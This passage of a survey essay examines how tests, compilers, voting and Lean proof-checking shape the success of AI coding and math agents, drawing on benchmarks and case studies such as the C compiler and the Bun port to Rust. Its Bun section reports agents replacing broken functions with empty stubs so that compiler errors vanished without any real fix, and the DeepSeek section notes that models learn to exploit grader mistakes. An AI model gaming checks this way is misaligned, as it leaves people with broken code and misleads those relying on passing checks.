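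DeskCheck solved more of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro than ordinary agents using the same models. The share solved rose from 54.7% to 65.3% with MiniMax-M3, from 53.1% to 59.4% with GPT-5.6-Luna, and from 42.8% to 51.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5. DeskCheck cost 2 to 28 cents more per task. Across the three models, it solved 220 tasks that the ordinary agents had not. When given two more attempts at each of these, the ordinary agents solved only 37, so luck explains little of the gain.

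One task asks for a function that decides whether a label such as "DVD" or "paperback" describes something other than a book. An ordinary agent tested its function on "DVD", "Audiobook", "paperback" and "Hardcover" and got the right answer for all four, but the function failed the benchmark's test on lowercase "dvd". DeskCheck, using the same model, included lowercase when it listed inputs to check. Its own test then failed, and it repaired the function. The failure report helped, but the agent got it only by first reasoning its way to an input that would make the function fail.

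Reasoning can also replace a test that is hard to run. In another task, a function had to raise an error when called from a program's main process. The ordinary agent spent 14 steps trying to set up a test with several processes, gave up, and submitted a fix that passed two of the five hidden tests. DeskCheck wrote the same faulty fix at first, traced it by hand, found that it would not raise the error, and corrected the condition.

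Liu and colleagues used MiniMax-M3 on 100 tasks to find out which reasoning steps mattered. They removed all the steps, then restored them one after another.

| Reasoning steps included | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Tracing calls to find the fault | 56 |
| The above, and tracing the first fix | 58 |
| The above, and checking each requirement | 61 |
| The above, and working out inputs and outputs before writing tests | 68 |

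The last step brought the largest gain, as one would expect if weak tests were the main problem. But with only 100 tasks, the smaller gains of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't compare reasoning with execution, because every version ran tests at the end.

Its results on locating the fault agree with those of Lin and colleagues. On 107 Python tasks, DeskCheck identified 61% to 69% of the functions that the official fix changed, before running any tests. SWE-Doctor, another system, ran an average of 13 tests per task with one model and 43 with another, but its diagnoses named only 18% and 28% of those functions, respectively. Its finished patches included around 60% of them, so the test runs may have shown the model how the program misbehaved, even if they didn't show where the fault was.

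### Translating a whole repository

An experiment on code translation seems to contradict the results on bug repair. *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that translates entire projects into another programming language. One agent studies the original project, a second plans the work, a third translates the code and its tests, and a fourth, the validator, runs the tests. The validator also writes tests for functions that the existing ones don't reach. When something fails, it reports the failing functions and error details to the translator, for up to five rounds.

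The researchers used it to translate 118 projects averaging about 2,000 lines each. The translations passed 86.5% of tests that people had checked. Without the validator, the pass rate fell by 30.3 percentage points, to about 56%. The researchers attribute the drop to errors piling up when no dedicated agent runs tests and diagnoses failures.

The comparison may not have removed error messages. Without a validator, the translator also did the validation, so it presumably still ran tests and read the results. It did lose a separate agent with a fresh context, the structured report and the organised rounds of repair. Its context also had to hold both the translation work and the test output, which the researchers say often caused memory problems. Scores also fell by 22.7 points without the agent that studies the project and by 25.3 without the planner, though neither agent tests the translation.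 Much of the 30.3 points could therefore come from dividing the work among agents. With one run per experiment, a difference of a few points between agents means little.

Even so, test results probably matter more in translation than in the repair of a single bug. The average project had 43 pieces to translate, so errors can accumulate as they did in the 50-step task, while a bug that needs one edit leaves much less opportunity for that. Translation errors also mask one another, because a test may run dozens of functions and fail because of any of them.

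Translation also supplies better tests than bug repair does, because the original program shows what the new one should do and its developers have already written expected answers. ReCodeAgent kept the expected value in all 1,891 translated equality tests that the researchers checked. An agent repairing a bug often has only a written report to go by. Banning all test runs during translation, as Lin and colleagues did for repair, would show how much this difference matters.

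Execution should matter even more when the source code doesn't contain the facts an agent needs. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes 100 tasks in which an agent has to connect services such as an online shop, a customer database and a mail server. In one, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script to send an email alert about products that were running low. The script reported three products when there were six. The agent couldn't have found the correct number by rereading the script, and it never compared the output with the shop's data.

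Insufficient verification of this kind accounted for 52% of the failures on these tasks, and in 95% of the successful attempts the agent queried the services to learn what they could do. The agents chose their own approach, so these figures don't show that making a weaker model check more would make it succeed. The researchers also used language models to help sort the attempts. Still, the contrast with bug repair is plausible, since a strong model can often find a faulty line by reading the code but can't learn the contents of a live database that way.

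### Strict and permissive languages

Programming languages differ in how much they check before a program runs. The compilers for Rust, Go, Java and C++ won't build a program with mismatched types, and the TypeScript compiler reports the mismatches as errors. Python runs the program anyway and stops only if it reaches an operation it can't perform. If coding is tractable because of early, local error reports, agents should do better in the stricter languages, provided that tasks in both kinds of language have reliable final tests.

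A second set of 100 tasks in *APEX-SWE* allows a rough comparison. The agent has to find and fix a fault using logs, developers' chat messages and the code. It starts without a failing test, but hidden tests check the result. The table shows the average result for 11 models and the individual results for two of the strongest.

| Language | Tasks | Average of 11 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
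|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25 | 27.3% | 32.0% | 45.3% |
| Go | 30 | 20.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| C++ | 10 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 43.3% |
| TypeScript | 25 | 12.1% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| Java | 10 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |

The one permissive language has the best average, contrary to the simple prediction. But the four strict languages also differ widely from one another, so the averages are weak evidence that strictness either helps or hurts.

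Kottamasu and colleagues suggest that agents do well in Python because they can run imperfect code and learn from what happens. They credit Go's result partly to its compile-time feedback, yet they say that TypeScript's strict type checking limits the feedback loop. They thus use feedback before the program runs to explain both a better result and a worse one, and no experiment separates the two explanations. Compilation was rarely the obstacle, since compilation errors made up 6% of the signs of failure they recorded on these tasks, and syntax errors 4%.

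The tasks also differ between the five languages. The Java tasks all use a single publishing platform, written in an unusual style that is hard for models, while the C++ tasks involve fairly self-contained code for embedded devices. In a language with ten tasks, each task is worth ten points. The gap between Python and TypeScript is about four tasks out of 25. Training data probably also contains more Python than most other languages, which would help models whatever the compiler does.

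The translations by Ibrahimzada and colleagues show no clear advantage for either strict or permissive languages. ReCodeAgent's translations into Rust, whose compiler is among the strictest, passed all 229 tests when the source was Go but only 71% when it was C. Its translations from Python to JavaScript, which is permissive, passed all 74 tests. Those from Java to Python passed 91%, and some of the failures came from faulty tests.

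Of the 182 tests that the Rust translations of C projects did not pass, 136 belonged to projects that never compiled. Rust's strict compiler rejects some code that C allows, such as passing a whole number where a function expects a character. An earlier agent mixed the two types in one project, and its translation failed to compile. ReCodeAgent avoided that mistake, but 11 of its 100 translations from C still failed to compile. A more permissive language would have run at least some of that code, which might have passed some of the tests despite its type mismatches.

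A strict compiler can also make the final check reject correct patches. With MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck and an ordinary agent both failed 234 tasks on SWE-bench Pro. Human reviewers compared the patches with the task descriptions and judged 94 of DeskCheck's and 96 of the other agent's to be correct. Of these 190 wrongly rejected patches, 125 were in Go. In one case, the hidden tests called helper functions by names that appeared only in the official fix, and DeskCheck had given its equivalent functions other names. An unknown name stops a whole Go test package from compiling, so none of the 33 tests ran. In Python, a missing helper function can leave the tests that don't call it unaffected. Low scores in a strict language may therefore partly reflect how its tests fail, which Liu and colleagues give as a main reason Go came out as the hardest language in their study.

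Records from one company suggest that type errors account for a small share of repairs even when strict checks are in force. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer's work on a product written in TypeScript and Python. The developer used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for 28 days, then OpenCode with compressed versions of the GLM-5.1 and 5.2 models for the next 28. Linting and type checking were mandatory throughout. The researchers counted a commit as a repair if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". By that measure, repairs made up 46% of commits in the first period and 75% in the second. Only 2 of the 113 repairs in the first period and 20 of the 275 in the second concerned syntax or types.

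So the weaker setup produced more type errors, yet over 90% of its repairs dealt with something else. This resembles what Mündler and colleagues found when they blocked type errors as a model wrote code. The count misses any error that the agent fixed before saving its work. The two periods also differed in model, agent program and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the type checker's effect.

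A fairer test of strictness would keep the language and the tasks the same. The same agent could repair the same TypeScript projects twice, once with the type checker's messages and once without them, and hidden tests would check how the finished program behaves each time. A third run could show the agent type errors from an unrelated project, to separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of another try.

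## Splitting large software projects into checkable parts

An agent has little to divide up when a bug needs only one edit. But a compiler or database can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, more than a model can hold in its context, so agents have to work on it in pieces. Software may therefore be tractable partly because it is easy to split into parts, regardless of what checks it has.

Writing a history book can be split into parts, but no tool can check them. Speeding up one short, tightly written function is the opposite case. A programmer can time the function after every change, so the feedback is frequent and exact, but two programmers can't share the job because each one's changes alter the effect of the other's.

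### Walls inside a program

Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts affect one another only weakly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, but the whole building takes days. One can therefore ignore the other rooms when studying a room over a few hours, and over a few days one needs to know only their average temperatures, not every cubicle's.

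Programmers divide large programs into modules. A module is a part of a program, often a single file, and its interface is what the rest of the program needs to know to use it, such as the names of its functions and the types of their inputs and results. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change, so that changing it affects only that module. In a shop's program, for example, one agent can rewrite the function that calculates the median price while another redesigns the checkout, as long as the function still takes a list of prices and returns a number.

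A type checker can enforce that much, but not the convention that a price of 0 means a cancelled order. If the checkout agent records free gifts as orders with a price of 0, the median function will leave them out, and both parts will still pass their own tests. *Arbiter* (2026) describes the same pattern in programs made of many small services, where each service works internally but bugs accumulate where the services interact.

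Version control software, usually Git, lets several agents change a project at once. Each works in its own copy and then merges its changes into a shared one. Git reports a conflict if two agents have changed the same lines. It would not report the problem with the free gifts, because the two pieces of code are in different files.

Splitting a project also requires deciding where one part ends and the next begins. In the translation system that Ibrahimzada and colleagues built, a planner lists every function to translate, chooses its new name and creates a skeleton of the new project before translation starts. Removing the planner hurt the translations nearly as much as removing the agent that runs the tests.

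### A C compiler and a test that sixteen agents couldn't share

In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini works at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The agents had no internet access and wrote 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

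No agent coordinated the others. Each one chose a task, claimed it by adding a text file to a shared folder, and deleted the file after merging its work. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. At first, the agents worked from test suites for C compilers, which had hundreds of independent tests and so gave them plenty of separate failures to fix. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

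Then the agents reached the kernel, which Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them didn't help. The final check was still reliable, since the kernel either worked or didn't, but it gave a single result for the whole kernel, so the agents couldn't use it to divide the work.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the script could switch some of them back to GCC and try again. Suppose the kernel had 1,024 files and the new compiler miscompiled 16 of them. An agent with 64 random files would have one miscompiled file on average, usually a different one from another agent's. An agent with exactly one could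 find it in six more builds by halving the selection each time.

This method turned a single final check into many intermediate ones, without anyone writing tests for individual files. It works because a C compiler translates each file separately, and a kernel can combine files compiled by two different compilers. As Simon would have expected, the files were not completely independent. Some pairs worked individually but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

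Carlini also had to adapt the checks to the agents. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so by default each ran a random sample of 1% or 10% of them. An agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could detect when it had broken something. Samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

Good tests and a way to divide them may not be enough for a weaker model. When Carlini tried Claude Opus 4.5 on the same project earlier, it produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Carlini later improved the tests and changed the model, so it's unclear from his account how much each contributed.

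### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and they kept finding crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so this too is an employee's account of his company's model. Some outside evidence that the result works comes from Willison (2026), who inspected Anthropic's widely used Claude Code program and found that it runs on the Rust version of Bun.

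Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that caused problems in Bun. A style guide could forbid the same errors, but people would have to enforce it. He was therefore porting Bun partly to get a better intermediate check.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then went through every data structure to determine how long its memory had to last. The results went into two documents for all the agents to follow. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448 Zig files in parallel. Sumner had banned slow commands, including Rust's build tool, so the agents could not compile the new code. Instead, two other copies of Claude reviewed each file against the original. At the end of this stage, none of the code worked. The agents could still divide the work without automatic checks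 because the Zig version already defined what each file had to do.

Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 crates, which are units that the compiler handles separately. After agents removed circular dependencies between crates, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Each error included a file name, so a script could sort the errors by crate and divide them among the 64 agents. The compiler ran once at the start of each round rather than after every edit, to keep the agents from interfering with one another. The agents therefore didn't get feedback at every step, and the errors were useful mainly as a list of separate jobs.

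When Sumner told the agents to get every crate to compile, they also began to replace faulty functions with empty ones, which removed the errors without fixing the code. He stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

The 1,610 saved changes from the compiler-error stage date from 6 May, but the last tests didn't pass until 14 May. When the program first compiled, it crashed on startup. Once agents had basic commands working, they could use Bun's existing tests, which its developers had written in TypeScript and which could therefore run unchanged on the Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million comparisons. Failing test files were also easy to divide among agents, and their number fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first run on Bun's test servers.

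The reviewing agents caught errors that the compiler missed. In one file that compiled cleanly, the code passed a block of memory to a C library, but Rust freed the block before the library used it. The Rust compiler didn't detect the error because it can't follow what a C library does with memory. The agent that found it saw only the changed code and had been told to assume the code was wrong.

The version that passed every test still had 19 known regressions by Sumner's count, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that only large projects exceeded. In another, a line that checked a condition also updated a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the released program, so a feature that worked for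 developers failed for some users.

Sumner, the engineer, tried to correct the agents' instructions rather than their code. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the project disrupted one another with Git commands, so he banned those commands and spread the agents over four copies. He also decided to translate everything at once and keep the old architecture. Before merging the new version, he made sure that the tests had run and that none had been skipped.

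Sumner didn't repeat the port without compiler feedback or without tests, so their separate effects are unknown. But his account shows that getting the code to compile was an early stage, and that passing the test suite was the condition for merging the port.

### A million steps with voting instead of checks

The compiler and Bun projects both had tools that could check individual parts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task into more than a million steps and used no such tool. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

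Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a model for each move. The model gets the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the request until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

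1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this formula to a model that gets each move right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes only about four calls per move, because the model usually gives the same answer each time. In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that made roughly one error per thousand moves, and required a lead of three. MAKER discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

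Voting takes the place of an intermediate check here. It only compares the model's answers with each other, not with an outside standard such as the language rules a compiler applies, so it fails wherever the model is consistently wrong. If the model gets a move right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it only 2% of the time. One such move is enough to ruin the whole solution, so the method needs steps of fairly uniform difficulty.

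In the puzzle Checkers Jumping, two blocks of pieces swap places along a row. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini model, with voting on each move, solved it in 76% of runs with 11 pieces per side but only 16% with 12. The larger puzzle takes just 168 moves. The model made almost no errors on most of them but was wrong more than half the time on a few.

With the alternative, LEAD, the model predicts eight moves at a time when the votes on a move disagree. It starts from both the current position and the one before it, and the system combines the predictions. This raised the success rates to 100% and 56%. Splitting a task too finely can therefore make some steps harder, because the model loses helpful context.

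Programming probably resembles Checkers Jumping more than the Towers of Hanoi because its steps vary in difficulty. Closing a bracket, for example, is much easier than choosing how to store a shop's orders. MAKER also counts answers as agreeing only if they are identical, but two correct versions of the same function rarely match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps themselves, and they leave open whether some important tasks can't be divided this way.

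### When the parts pass and the whole is poor

Carlini's compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. They can also be too large. To start on x86 processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler could translate this code correctly, but the result took more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler leaves that piece to GCC. A file's size is very easy to check at the end, but no particular instruction is wrong, so the check doesn't identify a part that an agent could fix.

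Security and configuration can fail in a similar way. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) examined 336 pieces of code from two leading models and 43 real projects written with AI. Some of the code tried to read settings that the project never defined. Some added a new web address to a service but left out the login check that protected all the others. Type checkers, tests and security scanners missed the vast majority of these failures, partly because the researchers looked for eight categories of failure, five of which existing tools didn't cover.

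Mothukuri and Parizi wrote their own detectors for those categories, so automatic checks can cover at least some properties of a whole system. A program can list every web address in a project and flag any that lacks a login check. But the program has to read several files together, and someone has to know the rule first.

Such a rule is harder to write for architecture. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages, and made them build each stage on their own earlier code. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and adds other languages in later stages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

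In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity sat in functions with more than ten separate paths through them. The share of wordy or duplicated code rose in 75.5% of runs. On average, both shares were about twice as high in the agents' code as in 473 open-source Python projects. Asking the agents for cleaner code gave a better first stage, but the code deteriorated just as fast in later stages.

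These agents never saw the tests, and the best model passed all of them at only 14.8% of the stages. The experiment therefore doesn't show that code can decay while every check passes. Rerunning it with visible tests would show whether good checks at each stage slow the decay.

### Software with no original to copy

The Rust version of Bun worked well as a whole. It was 2% to 5% faster than the Zig version in Sumner's benchmarks, and memory use in repeated builds fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. But the agents had copied an architecture that people had designed. The C compiler was new, but its agents had existing test suites and could compare it with GCC. In a review of that compiler summarised by Willison (2026), the compiler designer Chris Lattner expects rewriting and translation to become work for AI, and design to matter more as a result.

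Most new software has no earlier version to compare with, so the interfaces between its parts can be uncertain. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) tested AI-written Python modules with test suites that people had written separately. For 33 of 40 modules, the tests used names that the specification had left open. Modules whose specifications did set the names passed nearly all their tests. The others could satisfy their own specifications and still not work with code written by someone else.

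Agents can write the missing tests, but the tests may contain the same misreading of the request as the program, as with the cancelled orders. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading from the first agent's code or explanations. Even then, two copies of the same model may misread a request in the same way. If the shop were replacing an old program, an agent could run the old program on a list containing a 0 to see whether it counted the cancelled order. If the program is new, someone has to ask the shop whether cancelled orders should count.

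## Mathematics with final answers and with line-by-line proof checking

A competition problem in mathematics usually comes with an answer key, unlike a new program for a shop. For example, a problem might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are both, so the answer is 47. Someone who forgets to subtract the 6 gets 53. The key shows that 53 is wrong, but no tool points to the missing subtraction.

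Mathematicians can also write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where software checks each step as well as the whole proof. Mathematics therefore has some problems with only a check at the end and others with a check at every step as well, a combination that is rare in ordinary programming.

### How Lean checks a proof

This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

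```
1  theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
2    obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
3    obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
4    use m + n
5    linarith
```

Line 1 states the theorem. Each later line is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. Lines 2 and 3 write a as m + m and b as n + n. Line 4 gives m + n as half of the sum, which leaves an equation to prove. Line 5 calls linarith, a procedure for proving simple equations and inequalities.

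Lean records the state of the proof and any errors at each tactic, as Kim and Yun (2026) explain in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. A core program called the kernel then checks whether the completed proof is a valid proof of the original theorem. If a theorem about pairs of even numbers passes this check, it holds for every pair, whereas a test suite would try only some. The guarantee covers the theorem as written in Lean, so it is of little use if someone has translated the intended problem wrongly.

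Lean's error messages can be very informative. *OProver* (2026) reproduces one in which linarith failed to find a contradiction. The message lists the available facts, x ≤ y and y ≤ 0, so a reader can see that they don't contradict each other, since x = −1 and y = 0 satisfy both. Other messages concern only the language. According to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), syntax errors, unknown names and missing libraries typically stop Lean before it checks the proof.

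As with type checkers, the mistake may not be on the line that Lean reports. If line 4 were "use m", Lean would accept it, because any whole number is allowed there. The remaining equation would then be a + b = m + m, which is false unless b is 0, so Lean would report an error on line 5. Lean checks whether each step is legal but not whether the proof can still be completed. It is therefore not a process verifier in the sense of Botta and colleagues, and no program could be one for every theorem.

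Lean also makes proofs easy to split, because it accepts the placeholder "sorry" where part of a proof is missing. *APOLLO* (2025) describes a system that removes or replaces the failing parts of a proof until the file compiles, then treats each remaining "sorry" as a separate problem. The final check has to reject any proof that still contains one, as the verifier in *Ax-Prover* (2025) does.

### Training on final answers

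The best-documented case of training on final answers is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems. A mathematics solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the key, and a program earned one if it passed its tests. The only other reward was for presenting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, so no reward depended on whether individual steps were correct.

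The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers, its accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human contestant. This suggests that a model can become strong at a subject without early, local error reports.

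The model's pretraining data probably included many worked solutions, which demonstrate good steps but don't identify bad ones. DeepSeek's researchers also considered whether a base model's data might have included reasoning written by earlier AI systems, so they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first such system, OpenAI's o1. After this training, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 exam and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, against 7.9% and 4.6% for the version tuned in the usual way. The 2025 exam took place after Qwen2-Math-7B's release, so the model could not have memorised it in pretraining.

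Answer-only training did not work with every model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became longer and more repetitive. Qwen2-Math, which did improve, was no larger but specialises in mathematics. This fits the idea that a pretrained model must already be able to produce some correct answers before it can learn from checks on its final answers, although the models differed in other ways too.

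The same paper gives three reasons for not using a process reward model, a trained grader that scores each step. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, and retraining the grader takes more computation. DeepSeek's researchers found such graders good at choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. They add that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

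The evidence that checking final answers is enough for large gains comes mainly from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rewards are public. Other models also score highly on answer-checked problems, but it's unclear which feedback they learned from, because OpenAI and most of its competitors don't disclose everything they use in training. That may include step graders, formal proofs or solutions written by experts.

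### Rewards for individual steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in grade-school mathematics and found that both led to similar final-answer accuracy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and found that feedback on steps worked better.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained a grader to estimate the probability that each step of a solution was correct, using 800,000 labels from people paid to mark the steps of about 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 98% give 82%, and a single step at 10% keeps the score at or below 10%. A separate model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the grader chose one. Its choices were correct for 78.2% of 500 problems.

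A grader trained only on whether final answers were right did worse. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from for each problem, the step grader got 72.9% right and the answer grader 63.8%. Because the two had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that trained both types of grader on the same ones. The large grader supplied the step labels this time, and training on them again gave better results.

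This is good evidence that step labels produce a better grader. It doesn't show that rewarding each step makes a model better at mathematics, because the model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained on the grader's scores. The result is also consistent with DeepSeek's later experience that step graders are better at choosing answers than at training models.

DeepSeek's three objections don't apply to Lean, because tactics define the steps, Lean checks each one, and there is no trained grader to exploit. Kim and Yun used Lean to compare rewards for the final verdict, for individual steps, and for both. Every step in a valid proof scores 1. In an invalid proof, the steps before the first error score −0.05, and the erroneous step and all later ones score −0.1. Training subtracts the average success rate on the problem from these scores and applies the result to the first token of each tactic,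 because that token usually determines which tactic the model uses.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 theorems. The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on MiniF2F (school competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate exercises).

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Final verdict only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.8% | 59.2% |
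| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Adding step rewards to the final verdict raised the score by at most 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 MiniF2F problems. The benefit also depends on how the step reward is applied. Spreading it over all the tokens in a tactic lowered the score from 59.2% to 57.8%, no better than with the final verdict alone. But the final verdict alone barely improved either model, so this short training run isn't a strong test of any reward.

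The proof about even numbers suggests one reason for the small gains. If line 4 is "use m", it gets the milder penalty because Lean accepts it, while the sensible linarith on line 5 gets the harsher one. Other ways of turning Lean's reports into rewards have also had mixed results. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports 68.4% with a plain reward for success or failure. Of three finer rewards, one did slightly better and two slightly worse. One of the worse ones measured how a tactic changed the number of goals left to prove, which is a doubtful sign of progress because a good step often splits one goal into two.

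### Taking away Lean's error messages

Lean's error messages might still help a model while it works. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters to write proofs and correct them after reading these messages. With 32 attempts per problem, two rounds of correction raised its score on MiniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, correction raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

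Correction also gives a model more tries. Without it, the model needed 128 attempts per problem to score about as well on MiniF2F as it did with 32 corrected attempts. Each corrected attempt could contain three proofs, so 32 of them could contain 96, which is not far from 128. The difference in text was larger, because the limit was 40,000 tokens for a corrected attempt and 30,000 for an ordinary one. When Lin, Tang and colleagues allowed more rounds but removed the error messages, performance dropped significantly. So the messages helped the model revise its proofs, but this doesn't establish how revising compares with starting again.

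In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested the two questions separately. They took a failed proof for each of a set of hard MiniF2F problems and varied what a model saw before trying again. The models were the general-purpose Qwen3.6-27B, with extended reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in Lean. The table shows how many problems each solved in four tries. Where there are two numbers, they are the results for two ways of choosing the wrong message, at random or to match the right one in type and length.

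| What the model saw besides the theorem | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| The above and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The above, the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The above, the failed proof and a wrong message | 26 or 27 | 16 or 12 |
| The above and the right message, without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |
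| The above and a wrong message, without the failed proof | 39 or 47 | 32 or 32 |

Each model did worse when given its own failed proof, and the models often copied it. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced the failed proof exactly in 60.8% of its tries. When Li and Li gave it a failed proof of a different theorem instead, it copied its own earlier proof only 1.6% of the time and solved 33 problems rather than 14.

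For Qwen, the right error message undid most of this damage and worked better than a wrong one. Much of the benefit came from 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language. The message raised the number solved from 8 to 25 on these problems, but only from 10 to 15 on the other 117. Qwen mostly needed to learn that it was writing in an outdated language, which is useful but is little evidence about mathematical reasoning.

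No kind of feedback reliably beat a fresh start, and the same was true in a longer experiment with up to 64 tries at each of 11 problems. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it kept its failed proofs and their error messages, and in 62.8% when it started afresh each time. With so few problems, that gap could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's gap (24.5% against 75.3%) was too large for chance to explain.

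These results probably understate how much error messages can help a stronger prover. Neither model had the correction training that Goedel-Prover-V2 received, and the researchers chose problems that Qwen rarely solved. DeepSeek-Prover was also trained before many items in Lean's library were renamed, and a message that a name doesn't exist is of little use to a model that doesn't know the new one. Li and Li point out that *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, which used leading models that could search the library, found repeated refinement cheaper than fresh attempts.

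Better feedback may make mistakes easier to recover from without making them rarer. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes an agent for proofs about cryptography and compares it with and without a fuller description of the current state of the proof. With the fuller description, the agent spent much less of its budget recovering from errors, but it made them at a similar rate overall and made more of them in one class of proofs.

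### Proofs in ordinary language

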